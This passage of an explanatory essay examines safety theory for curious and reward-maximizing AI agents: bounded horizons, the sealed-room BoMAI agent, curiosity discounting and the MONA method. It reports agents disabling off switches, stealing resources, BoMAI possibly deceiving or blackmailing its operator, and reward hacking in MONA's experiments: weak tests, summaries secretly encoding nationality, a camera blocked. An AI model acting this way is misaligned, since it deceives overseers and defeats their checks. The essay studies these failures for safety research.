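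Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A person who has lost every means of harming himself has usually lost many other abilities too. Cohen and colleagues note that psychiatric hospitals restrict patients' access to pens to prevent self-harm. A chess program that cannot destroy itself, however, is not incapacitated in the ordinary sense.

The proof relies on the agent having to try everything. Suppose it follows some computable plan a hundred times in a recurring situation and then never again. Another computable environment might be identical up to that point but give the maximum reward forever after the 101st attempt. The agent would behave the same way in that environment and miss the reward, so it would not be strongly optimal there. It must therefore follow every such plan infinitely often, for any finite number of steps.

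If one of these plans carries at least a 1% risk of destruction each time, the agent has less than a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts and no chance of surviving forever. For a weakly optimal agent, the theorem covers only dangers that the agent can reach in a fixed fraction of all steps, so it might survive a danger that it can reach less and less often.

As a child, one author wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity by never finding out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test whether it could fly, even if it thought this unlikely.

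A short horizon does not prevent this, because the theorem makes no assumption about how quickly the agent discounts the future. The definitions of optimality and heaven do depend on that rate, however. A bounded horizon makes Inq's guarantee possible, and that guarantee requires Inq to keep taking the risks.

The assumption about heaven is fairly mild because it allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as the agent cannot get close to the maximum over its whole effective horizon. Cohen and colleagues add that the Thompson sampling agent, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even where this assumption fails. But the theorem does not specify when the agent would be destroyed, so it does not show that such an agent would endanger itself within any particular period.

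### Is asymptotic optimality worth having?

Given this result, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile. They also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from having the mentor act, the more likely it is to ask the mentor to do so. If Mentee's horizon is bounded, it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking approaches zero. Mentee is only as safe as the mentor, so its designers must trust the mentor not to explore recklessly.

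In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of the result, one participant asked for a weaker guarantee that did not amount to maximizing expected utility. The conclusion in a later comment was that such a guarantee is hard to find, because requiring an agent to do well across the environments its designers consider plausible, weighted by plausibility, amounts to maximizing expected utility. On this view, Bayesian optimality is the better standard because it does not require an agent to prepare for every conceivable world no matter what it sacrifices.

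The two standards lead to very different decisions at the cliff. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.6 per step if it stays, and jumping leads either to a reward of 1 per step forever or to death, which is worth 0. A Bayesian agent that has to decide now jumps only if the probability of the good outcome is above 60%. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually jump even if that probability is one in a billion.

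Leike's objection that AIXI's optimality depends too heavily on the prior applies to the Bayesian standard in general. An agent with a badly chosen prior could go forever without pulling a harmless lever and still count as optimal.

Choosing the Bayesian standard would change little for a knowledge-seeker. KL-KSA already maximizes its expected utility, and doing so still leads it to close the gaps in its knowledge. If it discounts geometrically and can learn what the jump does only by jumping, it may wait until everything else is less informative, but then it will jump.

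## Bounding the horizon as a safety measure

KL-KSA disables an off switch or builds instruments so that it can learn more later. A designer could try to remove that motive by choosing a horizon function that gives later steps little or no weight. However, an agent that gives less weight to future learning is also more willing to jump into an informative pit.

### Episodes, windows and steep discounts

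One way to bound the horizon is to divide the agent's life into episodes. An episode is a fixed lifetime that starts again whenever it ends:

w(t, k) = 1 if steps t and k belong to the same episode, and 0 otherwise

The agent keeps its history and beliefs from one episode to the next, but it gives weight only to what it will gain before the current episode ends. By Lattimore and Hutter's test, these weights are inconsistent, because steps in the next episode go from no weight to full weight when that episode begins. This does no harm by the agent's own standards, since during one episode it doesn't care what it will do in the next.

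To compare episodes with the other bounds, suppose an agent learns 1 bit per step by reading. At step 150 an archive opens, and whoever holds its key learns an extra 20 bits. The agent can steal the key only during the first 100 steps, and the theft takes five steps in which it learns nothing.

With episodes of 100 steps, the agent never steals the key, because the archive opens in the second episode. With a receding window of 100 steps, the archive doesn't count in the agent's plan until step 51. After that, stealing the key adds 15 bits to the plan, so the window only delays the theft. With geometric discounting, an agent that waits until its last chance, at step 96, steals the key if γ is above about 0.974. As with the instrument, a lower γ protects the key only while the agent still has something to read.

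Episodes remove only the agent's incentive to prepare in one episode for a later one, so they would not have protected the key if the agent could still have taken it after step 100.

| Bound | Incentives it removes | Incentives it delays or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | preparing for a later episode, or surviving into one | gains in a later episode, until that episode begins |
| Receding window of H steps | actions that pay off only H or more steps later | gains on a set date, until the date enters the window |
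| Steep geometric discounting | none completely | distant gains, until nothing nearer is worth as much |

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) introduces Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent designed around episodes. It maximizes rewards, like AIXI, but leaves exploration to a human, as Mentee does.

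BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If someone presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for the remaining steps. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

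At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the environment it considers most probable and plans to get as much reward as possible in that environment before the episode ends. In some episodes, however, a human mentor chooses all the actions instead. The probability of this is

min{1, η · expected information gain}

where η is a constant, and the information gain covers both the environment and the mentor's way of acting. If η is 0.5 and BoMAI expects to learn 0.4 bits from an episode with the mentor, the mentor takes over with probability 20%. The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner uses a similar rule to decide when to explore by itself.

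Like BayesExp, BoMAI has only a finite amount to learn, so it calls the mentor less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, but present this as speculation.

The safety argument depends on the assumption that no information can leave the room while the door is closed. BoMAI can then affect the outside world only through an operator who has left the room, and by that time it has received all its rewards for the episode. Power over the outside world is therefore useless to it. Episodes alone would not achieve this, because if BoMAI had an internet connection, it could try to seize control of its reward before the episode ended.

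But BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and it could reach the wrong conclusion. It might believe that its reward is the number the operator types, or the number that ends up in the computer's memory. Both beliefs fit the evidence as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. If BoMAI held the second belief, it might trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later change the stored rewards.

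Cohen and colleagues try to exclude such beliefs through the choice of starting weights. Each program in their environment class has limited memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Every extra cell of the limited memory multiplies the program's starting weight by β, a number below 1. With β = 1/2, ten extra cells make the weight about a thousand times smaller. A program can save memory by tracking only the room during an episode and working out afterwards what happened outside, unless outside events affect the rewards of the same episode.

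They call a model of the world benign if the rewards in it don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions caused during the same episode. Their theorem states that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. In this sense it lacks outside ambitions in the limit. The result rests on these assumptions:

- BoMAI gives some starting weight to the true environment and to the mentor's actual way of acting.
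- Its starting beliefs have finite entropy.
- Any model that is not benign but predicts almost perfectly needs more memory during an episode than the true environment does.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The third assumption is the most specific to this design, and the evidence for it is slight. Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks and found that those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea that modeling more of the world takes more memory, but we can infer little from it about a program that models a room and a planet.

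The theorem also doesn't establish when BoMAI becomes safe. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect BoMAI to learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Nobody can run BoMAI to check this, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over.

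Although the theorem is about rewards, the argument from isolation would also apply to KL-KSA in the same room. The agent could not learn anything from its effects on the outside world before the episode ended. It would still have a reason to get as much information as possible out of the operator.

### Discounting only the curiosity

Most practical agents have a task, and their designers add a bonus for curiosity to help them find rewards. A designer can then bound the curiosity alone, by giving each stream of rewards its own discount factor:

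V = V_E + V_I

V_E = expected value of Σₙ γ_Eⁿ · eₙ

V_I = expected value of Σₙ γ_Iⁿ · iₙ

Here eₙ is the task reward n steps ahead and iₙ is the curiosity bonus.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used this method to train an agent to play video games. One neural network learns to predict the output of another, whose random weights never change. The prediction error is high for unfamiliar screens, and the agent receives this error as its bonus.

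They tested several discount factors in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The agent did best with γ_E = 0.999 for task reward and γ_I = 0.99 for curiosity reward, which correspond to effective horizons of 4,603 and 459 steps. It did worse with both factors at 0.999 and much worse with both at 0.99. These results were averages of five runs, and when the researchers later repeated the best setting with ten, the results differed considerably. Without task reward, the longer curiosity horizon did no harm, and one agent that used it found 21 of the first level's 24 rooms.

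Burda and colleagues chose these numbers to get high scores, and the shorter curiosity horizon did not make the agent cautious. Once it had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or walking between laser gates. The researchers suggest that dangerous situations may have stayed interesting to the agent because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in its experience.

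Later designs have not always kept the separate horizons. An agent in *When should agents explore?* (2021) uses the same kind of bonus, but with a discount factor of 0.997 for both streams. *Adventurer* (2025) still estimates the two streams separately, which makes their balance easier to adjust. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a different limit, shrinking the weight of the whole bonus as the agent ages. It notes that a bonus that never fades may draw the agent away from the best way of doing its task. The evidence for separate discount factors remains thin, and Burda and colleagues' comparison measured game performance, not safety.

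This kind of bound has a more basic problem as a safety measure, which is that an agent can also seek information because it helps with its task. Suppose a machine has two levers. One makes the machine give a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other jams it permanently. The agent thinks each lever is equally likely to be the right one. It can guess now, or spend ten steps fetching a manual that identifies the right lever. With γ_E = 0.99, guessing is worth 50 and fetching the manual first is worth about 90.

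The agent therefore has an incentive to get the manual even if γ_I is zero or it has no curiosity bonus, and to break the lock if someone has locked the manual away. Only the task's discount factor, γ_E, matters here. The incentive disappears when γ_E falls below about 0.933, because ten steps of delay then reduce the reward's discounted value by more than half.

A far-sighted agent may also need survival and resources for its task, whether or not it is curious. Discounting the bonus removes only the desire for knowledge for its own sake. To remove the motives that come from the task, the designer has to bound the horizon of the task reward too, as BoMAI's designers did. The agent will then neglect anything whose benefits take longer than an episode to arrive.

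### Harm within the window and after it

A horizon counts steps, and an agent can do a lot in a few steps. An agent that acts a hundred times per second gets through 6,000 steps in a minute, which may be long enough to delete a hospital's records. A faster machine can do more per second under the same bound on steps. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) advise designers to keep each step safely below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable damage. They think this could severely constrain a system far more capable than people, though how severely is unknown.

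Shortening the horizon can also make an agent disregard the lasting effects of its actions. An agent with a fixed lifetime jumps into an open pit at its last step, and an episodic agent has a last step in every episode. If one test would teach the episodic agent more than the others but burn down its laboratory, the agent runs that test at the end of the first episode, however long the episode is.

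One reply is to isolate the agent and restore its surroundings after each episode. This works for a simulation, but not if the results leave the laboratory. For example, BoMAI's operator might leave with a convincing design for a harmful medicine. Because BoMAI is rewarded for convincing the operator, it has no reason to either prefer or avoid a harmful design.

Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may deceive the operator, but think people can fix this by trial and error. In the next episode, a team could ask BoMAI for the best argument against its earlier proposal, and so become better at judging the next one. This is a reasonable reply for mistakes that people can discover and undo, but it does not help if the first faulty design causes a catastrophe.

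Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would be indifferent to whether the threat came true. They answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving the room. But the operator would have to recognize which of his later actions BoMAI had arranged, and they acknowledge that he might serve as its agent without knowing it.

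### Experiments that take too long

A bounded agent also forgoes experiments that produce results only after the horizon. Burda and colleagues' agent ran into this problem in Montezuma's Revenge. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key can be used only once. To get through the last two doors, the player has to leave two easier doors closed. The agent rarely managed this, because opening a nearby door brought an immediate reward and the incentive to save the keys was too weak.

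Some important experiments are short. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent must choose between two permanent modes. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and the other turns on a display of random digits and colours, which follow a rule the agent already knows.

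An agent that maximizes information gain asks about the alarm at every finite horizon and with every discount factor below 1. Both kinds of entropy-seeking agent choose the display for every such discount factor, so shortening the horizon does not stop them from seeking noise. Removing the bound makes the information-seeker worse, because it then values both modes at 2 bits. It expects that waiting will eventually settle the question too, even though the alarm could still ring after any finite period of silence.

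For experiments that really do take a long time, Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose getting the foresight from someone else. Their method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an action to all the rewards that follow it. MONA adjusts it only to the reward for that step, which has two parts:

reward = immediate reward + approval

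Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing the outcome. An overseer who understood the keys and doors could approve of saving a key, and the agent would learn to save it without planning beyond the current step.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several steps to get a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at each step, MONA gives the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

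They compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments:

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes tests for a program, then the program | easy tests and bad programs that passed them | a lower measured reward, but better programs |
| A language model summarizes a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary | summaries that secretly encoded nationality | about the best score possible without using nationality |
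| An agent on a grid pushes a box into a hole while a camera watches | the agent blocked the camera and scored twice | the agent pushed in one box, as intended |

In the loan task, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time, so there was a strong incentive to cheat. The researchers confirmed the cheating by changing only the nationality in the applications. This sharply reduced the score of the ordinarily trained model but did not affect the score of the model trained with MONA.

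Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon in the grid task. With good approval, looking one step ahead was enough, and longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. With poor approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons. A horizon of several steps moves forward as the agent acts, and the researchers point out that rewards beyond it can still influence the agent indirectly, by shaping what it will do at its next few steps.

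The results depend on where the approval comes from. It has to reflect what the overseer thinks of the plan, not how well the plan works. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen copy of a model made after reading the summary. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, and the cheating came back.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer of the grid task with learned ones. In DeepMind's released data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases, and MONA with perfect approval never did. Heath also observed no cheating with his best learned overseer, but the agent completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, whereas the original runs took about a million, and most of his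 results come from single runs. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

Even with a good overseer, MONA recovers only the long experiments whose point the overseer can see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move in a 2016 match by the Go program AlphaGo, which top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as a tradeoff of the method, and do not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose mistakes people could usually still detect and correct.

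### Goals that outlast the training

The horizon of an ideal agent is part of its definition, but a designer who trains a neural network chooses only the horizon used in training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the network may learn a goal that extends further. A language model learns to predict one piece of text at a time and still writes coherent paragraphs, so an agent trained on single steps could also behave as if it had longer plans. MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step cheating, but it cannot guarantee that the agent has no such plans.

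*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and testing but different behaviour once people use the system.

For example, developers might train two curious robots in a laboratory that they restore to its original state every 100 steps. One learns the goal of gathering as much information as possible before the next reset, and the other learns the same goal without the deadline. Nothing carries over from one episode to the next, so both behave the same way throughout training. Outside the laboratory, where nobody resets anything, the second robot might start to collect equipment for experiments years away.

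The developers could test for the difference by letting something carry over between episodes, such as a key that opens a cupboard in the next one. If the robot takes the key, its horizon extends beyond the current episode. Leaving the key is weaker evidence of a short horizon, because the robot may not have wanted what was in the cupboard.

### Understanding without acting

Bengio and colleagues list a short planning horizon as one way to make AI agents less dangerous, along with narrower knowledge, fewer possible actions and a second system that checks what the agent is about to do. Their main proposal is Scientist AI, a system that is not an agent. One part generates theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

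Scientist AI resembles a universal knowledge-seeking agent that weighs explanations of the world but never acts to test them. Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilities are enough to design good experiments, so scientific discovery does not need an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Such a system could rank a hundred proposed experiments by expected information gain, and people would decide which to carry out.

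This removes the incentives that bounding the horizon only limits. A system that does not choose actions to reach a goal has no reason to protect itself or collect resources, no matter how far ahead it can predict. To keep the system from pursuing goals, Bengio and colleagues propose a training objective that does not depend on its effects on the real world. They also suggest asking it about imagined worlds in which it does not exist or has no influence, so that it cannot make its own predictions come true. They expect such a system to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computation would bring the system closer to it.

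The proposal is a research plan, and Bengio and colleagues treat agency that emerges unintentionally as a problem they have to guard against. How people use the system also matters. If a laboratory automatically carried out whichever experiment ranked highest, the laboratory and the system together would form a knowledge-seeker that looks one experiment ahead. It would have little reason to resist being switched off, but it would run a destructive experiment as soon as one ranked highest.

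People can prevent this by choosing the experiments themselves, but the system then learns less. A passive predictor sees only the results of what others decide to do. If two theories differ only in what they predict will happen after an experiment that nobody is willing to run, the system will never find out which is true.
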